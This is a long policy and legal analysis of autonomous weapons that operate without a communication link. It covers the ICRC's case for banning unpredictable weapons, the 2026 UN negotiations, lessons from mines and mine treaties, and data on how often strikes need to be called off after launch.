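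The tether requires less trust in software, but it works only where a cable or a sufficiently jam-resistant radio can reach the targets that matter. The operator also needs a clear enough picture, and enough time, to notice that something has changed. If a target lies beyond any dependable link, in a place that nobody can describe in advance, both forms of the middle view rule out launching the weapon.

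## The view that unpredictable weapons should be prohibited

Under the middle view, an armed force writes its own limits and can loosen them when a war goes badly. People who hold the third view want a treaty to restrict that freedom by prohibiting weapons whose effects the user cannot foresee, however useful they are. They include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, and campaigners such as Human Rights Watch. Many states also want a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published during a UN conference in November 2026.

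### What the ICRC would prohibit

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon's directive does. The weapon's sensors trigger a strike when they detect something that matches a general profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

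The ICRC defines such a weapon as unpredictable if its user cannot understand, predict and explain how it functions and what its effects will be. The user needs "a reasonable degree of certainty" about the effects, which requires knowing how the sensors work, what fits the target profile, how the weapon may malfunction and how it reacts to spoofing. A weapon can be unpredictable because of its design, as with software that keeps learning after launch, or because of the circumstances in which it is used. The ICRC would prohibit weapons that are unpredictable for either reason, so the same drone could be lawful over open sea but prohibited over a town.

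A lost link does not by itself make a weapon unpredictable. The ICRC would require that a person be able to supervise and deactivate an autonomous weapon as far as feasible. Where this is not feasible, the weapon would need an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC does not count locking onto a predefined target as autonomous selection, so its proposal mainly concerns weapons that search for targets. An FPV drone that locks onto a vehicle its pilot has chosen, for example, is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

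The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and a target profile cannot capture all the ways people show this. The first reported case of such drones killing soldiers was near Bakhmut in 2024. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes their Ukrainian maker: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If the maker was right, the drones' effect was predictable, so a ban on unpredictable weapons alone would not satisfy the ICRC.

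An ICRC official told Al-Monitor (2026) that the organisation does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons. It would restrict those it did not ban to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and to places without civilians, with limits on time, area and number of strikes. The ICRC would write the middle view's set limits into law and make them much tighter than those in the Pentagon's directive.

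### From Article 57 to a prohibition

The legal argument relies heavily on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the target turns out not to be military, or the civilian harm looks excessive, they must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

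These duties belong to people. The ICRC argues that although software can match a shape to a profile, a person has to judge whether the match is enough to make the attack lawful.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, before the weapon selects any target, the commander must be satisfied that every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in its operating area and at any time until it expires, allowing for foreseeable changes.

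| Duty | Drone locked onto a vehicle its pilot chose | Drone searching a district without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | The pilot does this on the video before the lock | The commander can check only the target profile and the area |
| Judge the expected civilian harm | For one stretch of road over about 20 seconds | For every place the drone might strike, over the whole flight |
| Cancel an unlawful attack | Impossible after the link fails, for seconds | Impossible after the link fails, possibly for hours |

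The commander of a searching drone can still meet the first two duties if the possible strikes are few and similar, as they might be against radars in an evacuated zone, but a commander who does not know how the weapon will behave cannot.

The drone that passes 200 civilian vehicles illustrates the difference between a dangerous weapon and an unpredictable one. If tests have established that its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, the chance that it attacks at least one of them is 18 percent. The commander can weigh that figure, and should probably not launch. The ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. But if the true rate under battlefield conditions could be anything from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle is somewhere between 2 and 87 percent,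 and nobody can use that range to compare expected harm with military advantage. The ICRC likens using an unpredictable weapon to "blind firing".

The duty to cancel an attack extends the argument to predictable weapons. The ICRC infers from this duty that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers must keep gathering information during the attack where feasible. If the attack begins at activation, the duty to cancel lasts for the whole flight, and a commander without a link cannot carry it out.

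### Who answers for a strike nobody saw

The ICRC's paper leaves accountability aside, but other supporters of a treaty treat it as central. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz applies the point to jamming. Liability under international criminal law depends on human intent tied to a specific attack. Once jamming cuts the link, only the decisions people made before launch can count, and those people chose a category of target without seeing the object the weapon would hit. Afterwards, nobody can verify what the weapon detected. A commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact is therefore unlikely to face prosecution.

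Forensic analysis showed that a Russian drone sent to attack propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 flew without a communication link. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that "the drone operators selected a target category, not a victim."

The difficulty over intent also arises with other weapons. A gun crew that hits a house by mistake does not intend the deaths it causes. Some launches are wrongful whatever happens later. If a commander sends a drone into a busy district knowing that ordinary cars may trigger an attack, a court can examine that decision without knowing what the drone detected.

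The missing evidence is a problem more specific to these weapons. The crew of an ordinary FPV drone can record what the pilot saw, but a drone out of contact sends no video, and the explosion may destroy whatever it stored. Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes three remedies that would help without a ban on the weapons: better records, enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

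### The reply that the law asks only for what is feasible

Opponents of new prohibitions answer that existing law already assigns responsibility. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has defended this position. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz summarises it, the operators who deploy a weapon remain responsible for the consequences, including for assessing precautions.

On this reading, the duty falls on the person who launches the weapon and requires only feasible precautions. Treaties on mines and incendiary weapons define feasible as what is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military considerations. If jamming makes the drone unreachable, nobody can feasibly cancel the attack, and failing to cancel it breaks no rule.

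Some governments hold a similar view. On 4 September 2026, Türkiye told a UN expert group that its references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Russia's delegate went further the following week, saying that Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

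The ICRC replies that choosing a weapon is itself a precaution, so an attacker cannot choose one that makes cancellation impossible and then argue that cancellation was not feasible. The feasibility test includes measures that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If another weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use it.

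This argument is persuasive where a fibre-optic drone could have reached the same target. It is much less persuasive where no usable weapon could be recalled, and the ICRC does not claim that the law always requires a weapon that can be. However, the ban on indiscriminate attacks does not depend on feasibility, so an army may not fire a weapon that it cannot direct at a military objective, even if it has no other. This is the ICRC's strongest argument, but it applies only to weapons whose effects really cannot be foreseen or limited, and not every weapon that has lost its link is of that kind.

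### What states agreed in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict specific weapons, such as blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block them. From 2024, a Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted elements for a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

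Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its human operator. The chair explained before adoption that a weapon's capability determines whether it meets this description, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can pick its own targets when jammed would therefore count, even if its crew always picks them in practice. This description is broader than the Pentagon's, which depends on intended function.

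The chair also distinguished between groups and classes of targets. People have made the selection if the attackers identified a particular formation themselves, but the weapon makes the selection if they give it a class of objects to choose from. This distinction resembles the Pentagon's rule on preselected targets, and it does not cover the case where the formation scatters before the weapon arrives.

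*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, points to another gap. The report covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together", and in a network that combination can change from one attack to the next. Jamming causes such a change by cutting a weapon off from sensors elsewhere that normally help it identify targets.

A July draft came close to the ICRC's main demand. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 32 prohibited the use of these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Another paragraph required predictability and reliability. The ICRC objected that the draft did not ban targeting people and had dropped a clause from earlier versions that limited targets to objects military by nature. Human Rights Watch's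 *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) notes that the draft also required the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. Without a communication link, only an onboard mechanism could do that.

The final text was weaker than many states wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. According to the chair's summary, the text still requires human judgement and control, and people must be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

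Those negotiations did not begin. At the treaty's review conference in Geneva, seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, led the push for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The talks broke down before dawn on 21 November after Russian objections, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The parties agreed only that states should "elaborate by consensus" an instrument. Drafting will continue until 2028, and the experts will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

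Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the Geneva talks, as states did for anti-personnel mines. According to Le Poidevin's report for Reuters, In den Bosch had warned in March that some countries might do so if those talks failed. They could adopt a separate treaty without Russia's consent, but it would bind Russia only if Russia joined.

### When a prohibition would be justified

The case for a prohibition depends on whether testing can narrow the uncertainty about how a weapon will behave in battle. If testing can narrow a range of 2 to 87 percent to within a few percentage points of a known figure, commanders can decide where the weapon is safe enough to use, and fixed limits may be enough. If the enemy's jamming, decoys and disguises keep the range wide despite testing, commanders cannot make the judgements the law requires. A prohibition is then justified for weapons that search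 among civilians, though not for every weapon without a communication link.

A new treaty must also change what armed forces do. The ICRC believes that existing law already forbids weapons whose effects the user cannot predict, so a treaty would mainly settle disputes about what that means and make violations easier to identify. The treaty would be hard to enforce because predictability depends on software and conditions of use, so an inspector cannot judge it by looking at a drone. Autonomous drones have already killed people in Ukraine, whereas the ICRC observes that the most successful bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before armies had fielded the weapon.

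The ban must also be militarily acceptable. It would still allow terminal autonomy, so a force that obeyed it would lose only the strikes that require a weapon to search unpredictably. For a country at war with an enemy outside the treaty, that loss is acceptable only if other weapons can reach most of those targets, or if the banned weapons would have hit its own civilians and soldiers too often to be worth launching.

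## What land and sea mines show about weapons that cannot be recalled

Armies and navies have laid mines for well over a century, so there is a long record of how weapons without recall behave and how well treaties on them work. A mine is the simplest weapon that works without a communication link. A person chooses where to put it and leaves, and whatever later sets off the trigger becomes the target. Mines can stay active for decades, which makes them an extreme case of a weapon that cannot be recalled.

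### How a mine picks its target

Contact mines explode when something touches or presses them. The classic naval type floats below the surface on a cable anchored to the seabed, with lead horns sticking out of its casing. When a hull bends a horn, a glass tube of acid inside it breaks, the acid completes a battery, and the current fires the charge. On land, a footstep on a pressure plate or a tug on a tripwire can set off a mine. An anti-vehicle mine typically needs a load of more than 100 kilograms, so either a school bus or an armoured truck can set it off.

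Influence mines fire without being touched. Their sensors detect a ship by its steel hull's distortion of the earth's magnetic field, the noise of its propellers, and the drop in water pressure beneath it as it moves. Designers often combine sensors so that the mine fires only if two or more readings match, and some add a counter that lets a set number of ships pass first. Combined sensors can distinguish a large ship from a small one, but a warship and a tanker may produce similar readings. The sensors also cannot detect that a ceasefire has begun.

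Homing mines release a weapon that chases the target. The US Navy's CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", entered service in the late 1970s and consisted of a Mark 46 torpedo inside a capsule moored in deep water. Its acoustic sensors listened for submarines and filtered out surface ships. When a sound matched the profile of a submarine, the capsule released the torpedo, which searched with its own sonar and homed in on what it found. Because a profile that fits submarines in general can't distinguish friendly ones from enemy ones, the minefield's planners had to keep friendly submarines out of it.

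All of these are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. CAPTOR is the closest to a modern searching drone, because a person chose only a class of target and where the mine would wait for it.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

The *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) calls it "impossible to forbid" these mines and limits them instead. Article 1 directly caps exposure time by allowing drifting mines only if they become inert within an hour of leaving their user's control. In a one-knot current, a mine drifts about 1.9 km in that hour. A mine that stayed live would drift about 44 km in a day and keep going.

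The same article requires a moored mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo to become harmless once it has missed. It sets no fixed time limit for a mine that stays moored. The drafters evidently treated a known position as a partial substitute for control, and were strictest about weapons that had left the place or path their users intended.

Other articles are much less strict. States must "do their utmost" to make moored mines harmless within a limited time, and to remove them after the war. If they stop watching a minefield, they must publish the danger zone, but only once military needs permit. They may not mine an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting merchant ships, but a navy can comply by naming a second object. States with older mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", but they had no deadline and could keep using the mines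 until then.

Article 7 weakened the convention most, by limiting it to wars in which every belligerent has joined it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, it has never strictly applied in any war since. It also covers only contact mines, which leaves out the influence mines that navies developed soon afterwards. The history nevertheless concludes that the convention shaped customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their own practice. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise become outdated before it is tested in a war if its text is tied to one kind of trigger.

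### What the 1996 limits allow

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, belongs to the convention under which states have been discussing autonomous weapons. It covers mines on land but not anti-ship mines. It sets numerical requirements for self-destruction, which explodes the mine after a set time, and self-deactivation, which makes the mine inert when a component it needs, such as a battery, is permanently used up.

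The protocol's technical annex allows no more than 10 percent of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery, rockets or aircraft to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 1,000 of 10,000 activated mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up must therefore disable at least 990 of them, leaving no more than 10 live after 120 days.

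Multiplying the number of live mines by the days they stay live gives a rough measure of the danger. The figures below assume that nobody clears the mines or steps on them, and that every mine stays live as long as the limits allow.

| | 10,000 mines without a timer | 10,000 mines at the protocol's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Live during the first 30 days | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Live from day 30 to day 120 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
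| Live after day 120 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Mine-days over ten years | 36.5 million | About 425,000 |

The limits cut total mine-days by a factor of about 86, which is the strongest evidence on mines in favor of a time limit. But 300,000 of the remaining 425,000 mine-days fall in the first month, before the timer takes effect. A self-destruct mechanism therefore protects a farmer who returns after the war but does very little for a family fleeing across the field in the second week.

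The protocol also allows hand-laid anti-personnel mines that do not self-destruct, provided that soldiers monitor the area, a fence keeps civilians out, and the force clears the mines before it leaves. If the enemy drives the force out, these duties lapse until it regains the ground. These mines are therefore most likely to remain active without supervision in territory that has changed hands.

The rules for anti-vehicle mines are looser. Scattered ones need a self-destruct or neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and the annex gives no failure rate for them. A force that scatters mines of any kind also need only record an estimate of the area, based on its corner points, whereas a force that lays them by hand must record the exact location of each one where feasible.

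### How self-destructing mines performed

These percentages are standards for design and construction, and mines in sand or mud may do worse. The best-known field evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Pentagon put their reliability at 99.99 percent, which would have left about 12 unexploded. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that a contractor clearing one sector of the Kuwaiti battlefield had recovered well over 1,000 American mines that had not self-destructed.

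If all 118,000 mines had landed in that one sector, a thousand failures would be 0.85 percent, or 85 times the advertised rate. The real rate there was presumably higher, because many of the mines landed elsewhere, but it may still have been within the protocol's very forgiving limit of 10 percent. The count also does not show how many of the failed mines could still have exploded. Most of their batteries had probably run down, but clearance workers have to treat each one as live.

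This case is relevant to the disagreement over whether testing can make a weapon predictable. A timer is about the simplest thing an engineer could test, and the result was still wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred. Target-recognition software is far more complicated. Its errors may also be harder to detect. Clearance teams could find and count the timer failures, but a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle and destroys itself leaves much less evidence.

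### Who the mines hurt

*Landmine Monitor 2026*, published in November by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, contains the latest annual count. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the researchers recorded 6,929 casualties in 2025, about 84 percent of them civilians. At least 1,955 of the casualties died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026).

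Myanmar had the most casualties of any country, 1,891, in a civil war in which both sides use mines widely. Syria better illustrates why recall matters. Casualties there rose by more than half, to 1,602, after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024 and large numbers of civilians returned home. The fighting had moved on and the people crossing the ground were no longer soldiers, but the mines were still active and nobody could disarm them remotely.

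The total includes victims of unexploded shells and bombs, so it overstates the harm from mines alone. The 84 percent is not an error rate, because armies tend to keep their own losses quiet, which inflates the civilian share, and because casualty figures don't count the times a minefield works by making an enemy column turn back. The figures do show that civilians suffer most of the recorded harm, often long after the weapons' military purpose has gone.

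They also give some idea of what a treaty can do. *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II* reprints a preamble that describes anti-personnel mines as killing or maiming "hundreds of people every week". The 2025 total averages 133 a week, even with other ordnance included. Neither number is exact, and clearance and the end of several wars must account for part of the fall.

Because mines cannot be recalled once laid, people have to clear them by hand, one at a time. Teams around the world cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). That is an average of one mine for every 1,400 square metres, about the area of five tennis courts.

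### The Strait of Hormuz and the Black Sea

Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed on 2 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, and laid mines there. US officials told the New York Times in April that Iran had laid them haphazardly and could not find them all. *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?* (Chihi, 2026) relays that account and adds that currents may have carried some mines away. The officials were describing an enemy, but Iran's foreign minister did say that any reopening would have to take account of "technical constraints".

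The loss of recall became a diplomatic problem for Iran. President Trump had made a temporary ceasefire depend on the "full, immediate and safe" reopening of the strait. A government can order missile crews to stop firing within the hour, but Iran could not make the strait safe on demand if it did not know where its mines were. It later promised to remove them under a memorandum with Washington. The memorandum collapsed and the mines remained in place, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

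In late June, the UN's International Maritime Organization estimated that about 80 mines lay in the historic shipping lanes of the Strait of Hormuz (gCaptain, *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz's Shipping Lanes*, 2026). US Navy underwater drones eventually found more than 100 suspicious objects. Clearance took four and a half months, according to Kazianis in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (2026). He also reports Tehran's claim that only Iran knows where the mines are, which is hard to reconcile with what US officials said in April.

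On 27 August, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, announced that they had cleared Iran's mines from the established lanes through the Strait of Hormuz. The announcement did not cover the rest of the strait. The same day, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant shipping, warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, reports both statements. US forces had helped 37 ships through the strait over the previous two days, compared with an average of 138 transits a day in 2025. Mines were only part of the reason for the reduced traffic, since Iran was also firing drones and missiles at ships and the United States was running a blockade.

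Since then the two governments have disagreed about whether mines are hitting ships at all. In September, US Central Command rejected an Iranian claim that a tanker had struck a mine and said that Iran had attacked the ship (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Rejects Iran’s Mine Claim as Hormuz Shipping Threat Remains Severe*). In October the command denied further reports, but Hilotin notes in *US military rejects Iranian mine-strike claims, says Hormuz transit lanes remain 'clear'* that it did not say which incidents it meant. On 25 November, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that two tankers had hit mines and caught fire (Oman Observer, 2026, *Iran says ships hit mines in Hormuz, warns vessels to coordinate passage*).

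Iran and the United States each have an interest in having their version believed. Fear of mines pushes shipowners to ask Iran for a safe route, while the United States wants them to trust the lanes it cleared. A mine sends no report and destroys itself when it explodes, so outsiders have little evidence to check either version. Investigators face the same difficulty after a strike by a drone that has no communication link.

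The 1907 rule requires a moored mine to become inert when its cable breaks, but at least one mine drifting in the Black Sea in 2022 was still live. In March, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Turkish and Romanian navy teams disposed of contact mines that had drifted across the sea. Russia said that storms had torn them from Ukrainian moorings, and Ukraine said that Russia had set them adrift. In September, a drifting mine exploded against a Romanian minesweeper whose crew was trying to dispose of it.

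### Why five states left the Ottawa treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa treaty, goes further than Amended Protocol II by prohibiting all anti-personnel mines that are set off by the victim, including those that self-destruct. It is the closest thing to a working model for a ban on unpredictable weapons. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines, or charges that a soldier fires by remote control after seeing the target.

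Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) gives their reason as growing military threats from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has mined Ukraine extensively. A minefield needs no crew once soldiers have laid it, and jamming cannot affect it. It slows an attacker along a border that a small army cannot fully man, and gives the defenders' artillery time to fire. The argument that weapons without communication links are worth their drawbacks rests on much the same points.

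These governments also expect to lay any mines on their own soil, which makes theirs a favourable case. They can map the fields, move people out and clear the mines themselves. Their own citizens would bear the risk, so the governments cannot be accused of pushing it onto foreigners.

All five states that withdrew are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so they remain bound by its rules on timers, fences and records. They have moved from a prohibition to fixed limits that a frightened government could accept.

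Under Article 20 of the treaty, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but not while the state is in an armed conflict. Ukraine was already at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls unlawful. The rule is meant to stop governments from dropping the ban as soon as they want the weapon. It also gives a country that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace, which may have influenced Ukraine's neighbours.

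Five countries left the treaty, but it still binds 162, including Norway, which also borders Russia and decided to stay. The five left to have the option of using mines, so their choice is evidence of what defence ministries believe about mines, but little evidence of how well mines would work. Most of the 162 have never had to choose between the ban and an invading army. The countries that left were those that thought they might have to, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably lose members in the same way.

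### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The comparison between a mine and a searching drone without a communication link is soundest on recall, because the user cannot change what either weapon does after releasing it. Both also respond to a proxy for what the user cares about. A pressure plate measures weight and a drone's software compares shapes, but neither assesses whether an attack would be lawful.

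A camera with recognition software can tell a tank from a bus most of the time, so it makes fewer mistakes per encounter than a pressure plate, which cannot distinguish them. The plate's mistakes are easier to foresee, because anyone can look up the load that sets it off, and an inspector can open the casing and test the timer.

Drones are dangerous for less time than mines. Counted over ten years, the 10,000 mines at the protocol's limits stay live for an average of about 42 days each, or roughly 1,000 hours. A drone that searches for an hour is dangerous for about a thousandth of that time, and it leaves no lasting hazard unless it comes down with a live warhead.

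A land mine is easier to avoid than a drone because it stays where someone put it, so people can map it, fence it off or walk around it. This advantage depends on someone recording where mines are laid, and it is unclear whether anyone did at Hormuz. The 1907 rule's one-hour limit would do much less to contain a drone than a drifting mine. In an hour, a drone flying at 25 metres per second can cover 90 km, while a drifting mine covers 1.9 km, so the drone could reach an area more than 2,000 times as large. A one-hour limit for drones would therefore need an area limit as well.

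Duration and distance matter because they determine how many civilians come close enough to risk triggering the weapon. A mine in an abandoned field may lie there for a year without anyone coming near it, while the searching drone in the earlier example passes 200 civilian vehicles in a single flight. A short life therefore does not by itself make a drone safer than a mine, and over a busy district the drone may well be more dangerous.

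Some weapons combine features of mines and drones. CAPTOR waited in place like a mine, then pursued its target. Drone crews in Ukraine already land aircraft beside roads to wait for passing vehicles while a pilot watches through the camera. If software replaced the pilot, the aircraft would become a mine that could fly to its victim. It would have the long exposure time of a minefield, but a fence could not contain it.

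## How often a weapon needs to be called off

A mine that lies in the ground for years will outlast almost any reason for laying it, but a drone that flies for 20 seconds or an hour may finish its flight while the reason for launching it still holds. How much the drone's user loses without recall depends on how often something happens during the flight that ought to stop the attack.

Let r be the number of such changes per hour and t the exposure time in hours. If changes come at random and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one before impact is

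1 − e^(−rt)

Dividing the flight into very short slices shows why. The chance that nothing changes in any one slice is slightly below one, and multiplying those chances together gives e^(−rt), the chance that nothing changes during the whole flight. The earlier assumption of one change every two hours corresponds to r = 0.5 per hour.

| Changes per hour | 20 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours |
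|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 0.8% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 8% | 39% | 98% |
| 5 | 3% | 57% | 99% | Almost 100% |

For a 20-second final run, a poor estimate of the rate of change r has little effect on the conclusion. Even at five changes per hour, 97 targets in 100 are still right to hit at impact. Over an hour, the same uncertainty about r means that the chance a target is no longer right to hit could be anywhere from 5 percent to near certainty.

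The 98 percent figure for an eight-hour flight is the chance that something changes at some point, but many changes are temporary. A bus that stops beside the target, for example, drives off again. If such interruptions come once every two hours and last two minutes on average, one is under way about 1.6 percent of the time, however long the weapon has been in the air. Long flights are dangerous mainly because of lasting changes, such as a ceasefire, an advance by friendly troops or a family's return to its house, since the chance that one has happened keeps growing.

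The model also assumes that the operator judged the scene correctly at launch. If the operator picked the wrong car, the attack is wrong from the start, whatever the value of r.

### Strikes in which the scene changed after release

The best public evidence on r comes from the American air campaign against Islamic State, run by US Central Command (CENTCOM). CENTCOM's *November 9* (2016) describes 24 strikes from November 2015 to September 2016 that may have harmed civilians. CENTCOM found that in 13 of them, people had entered the target area after the aircraft released its weapon. By its figures, those 13 strikes caused 24 of the 64 deaths and all eight injuries.

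CENTCOM's *Combined Joint Task Force* (2016) reported seven coalition strikes that killed 54 people. In three of them, conditions at the target changed after the weapon was released. In the worst of the three, a vehicle slowed down in a populated area while the munition was on its way, and 15 civilians died. A drone locked onto that vehicle would have followed it into the populated area.

Late changes explain 16 of the 31 strikes but only 41 of the 118 deaths. The deadliest error was present at launch. In that strike, up to 24 civilians died among fighters in a staging area where nobody had seen a civilian for 24 hours. Even if every strike with a late change had been aborted, about two-thirds of the deaths on these lists would still have occurred.

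The lists also allow a crude estimate of r. A later bulletin in the same series, CENTCOM's *Combined Joint Task Force*, counts 34,547 coalition strikes between August 2014 and June 2019, or about 585 a month. Allies flew roughly 140 of those a month in the first two years, according to figures in Oakford (2016), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars. That leaves about 4,300 American strikes during the period the first list covers, so a recorded late change harmed civilians in about one strike in 330. If the weapons took 30 seconds to arrive, which is a guess, r is 0.36 per hour.

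That is close to the illustrative 0.5, but partly by luck. The true rate could be much higher. The United States had admitted 119 civilian deaths by then, while Airwars put the minimum at more than 1,800. People who walked into the target area and escaped unhurt are not counted.

The command also had a reason to prefer this explanation, because nobody is to blame when a passer-by arrives too late for the weapon to be diverted. Oakford examines a strike on two cars in Raqqa on 1 April 2016. The command said that three civilians had appeared after release and that it had no opportunity to "shift cold", meaning to steer the weapon somewhere harmless. But the cars stood in a narrow street beside a mosque, and by one local account the strike came just after Friday prayers. People leaving a mosque on a Friday are foreseeable, so this looks at least partly like a mistake at launch. The case also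 shows that r is not steady, since it jumps when prayers end or a school closes.

The rate appears far lower in British records, but those records are less reliable. Britain launched more than 4,300 munitions in the same war and admitted one civilian death, that of a motorcyclist who crossed the strike area at the last moment in March 2018. Dyke and Graham-Harrison (2023) found that Britain's log of strikes that killed militants has no entry for that attack, and that the coalition had no record of the death.

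### Aborts that worked, and aborts nobody ordered

Casualty lists leave out attacks that someone stopped in time. The most useful figure on such attacks is for the Switchblade, a small American missile that circles until its operator sends it into a dive. US troops began using it in Afghanistan in 2012. If the operator pulls back on the joystick at least four seconds before detonation, the missile climbs away and can attack another target or explode in the air. William Nichols, who headed the Army's programme, told C4ISRNET (2015) that this feature had prevented civilian casualties "on more than a dozen occasions".

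Nichols compared the Switchblade with mortars and would not say how many Switchblades the troops had fired. A dozen call-offs would be about 1 percent of 1,000 firings, or 6 percent of 200. The manufacturer, AeroVironment, has since cited "hundreds of combat engagements" over 13 years, but that total includes later wars, so it cannot be used to calculate the rate.

Both percentages are well above the model's 0.3 percent for a short final run. One likely reason is that the operator's view improves as the missile gets closer, so a wave-off can also correct a mistake that was there from the start. The model counts only changes, not these corrections, so it undervalues the link.

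Even with a good link, a weapon cannot be called off in the last seconds before impact. If the cut-off is four seconds, the link would shorten a 20-second exposure time by four-fifths. At r = 0.5 per hour, this would prevent one strike in 450 from hitting a scene that has changed.

Armed forces sometimes publish footage of an abort. TheBlaze's *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact* (2014) describes an Israeli video in which a missile aimed at a suspected militant in Gaza appears to turn away after civilians enter the area. The video is good evidence that such aborts are possible, but the army chose what to release, so it is a poor guide to how common they are.

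Operators also miss chances to abort when the link is working, because it does little for an operator who is already convinced that the target is valid. Human Rights Watch's *Precisely Wrong* (2009) investigated six Israeli drone strikes in Gaza that killed 29 civilians, eight of them children. The missiles carried cameras, and an operator with doubts could have diverted them up to the last moments. In one strike, which killed nine civilians, the Israeli military said that men were loading Grad rockets onto a truck. They were loading oxygen tanks, which were visibly shorter.

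Calling off a strike also depends on the crew noticing a reason to do so. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the crew mistook a family's Toyota for a militant's car, according to The Conversation. Video showed a child in the strike zone two minutes before launch. The Air Force inspector general said the child was easy to miss in real time, Common Dreams (2021) reported.

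### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The crews in the "Terminator mode" test had no picture to watch, so they could not have missed anything in it. Matthew Sparkes reported the test in New Scientist on 10 June 2026, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises his account. His account relies on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who described the test at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy.

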